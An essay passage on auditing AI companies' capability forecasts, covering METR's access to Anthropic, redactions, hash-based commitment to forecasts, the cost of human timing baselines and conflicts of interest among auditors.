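Auditors should state in the certificate what level of access they had, much as an oil company must now disclose what share of its reserves an outside firm examined. Otherwise a reader might give a test of the released model the same weight as an investigation of the AI company's internal forecasts.

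Continuing access could be most valuable for auditing forecasts, because an auditor would see them before the results. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic already showed METR its forecasts of a future model's results during the October investigation. If METR can compare those forecasts with the finished model's scores, it will be able to test them knowing that the company couldn't revise them afterwards.

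Companies object that this evidence is too sensitive to publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for hiding methods, but a much weaker one for hiding whether last year's forecasts came true.

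A company could keep a forecast secret and still prove when the company made it. It would publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, and release the text after the forecast's target date. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed. The company would have to register all its forecasts this way, or it could register ten contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true.

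Cost is a bigger obstacle for long tasks. To check a claim about work that takes a few days, an evaluator needs to know how long skilled people take to do it. If 50 tasks take three days each and three people attempt every one, the timing alone takes 450 working days, or about two years of one researcher's time. The tasks also have to stay secret, and they may be too easy for a new model within months. An auditor could save money by timing people on only a random sample of the tasks, but the resulting estimates would have wider intervals.

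There may also be too few people to do the work. According to Business Standard, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. AI companies want the same people. During work on METR's October report, Anthropic offered a job to one of the co-authors, who declined it. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to step aside. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of auditors further, at least until more people train for the job outside the companies.

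Some of the scoring needs no such expertise. A clerk with a dated copy of each forecast could record whether the company named a test, a probability and a deadline, and whether it later changed any of them. OpenAI's March 2028 target would fail that check today, though the company has well over a year to add what is missing.
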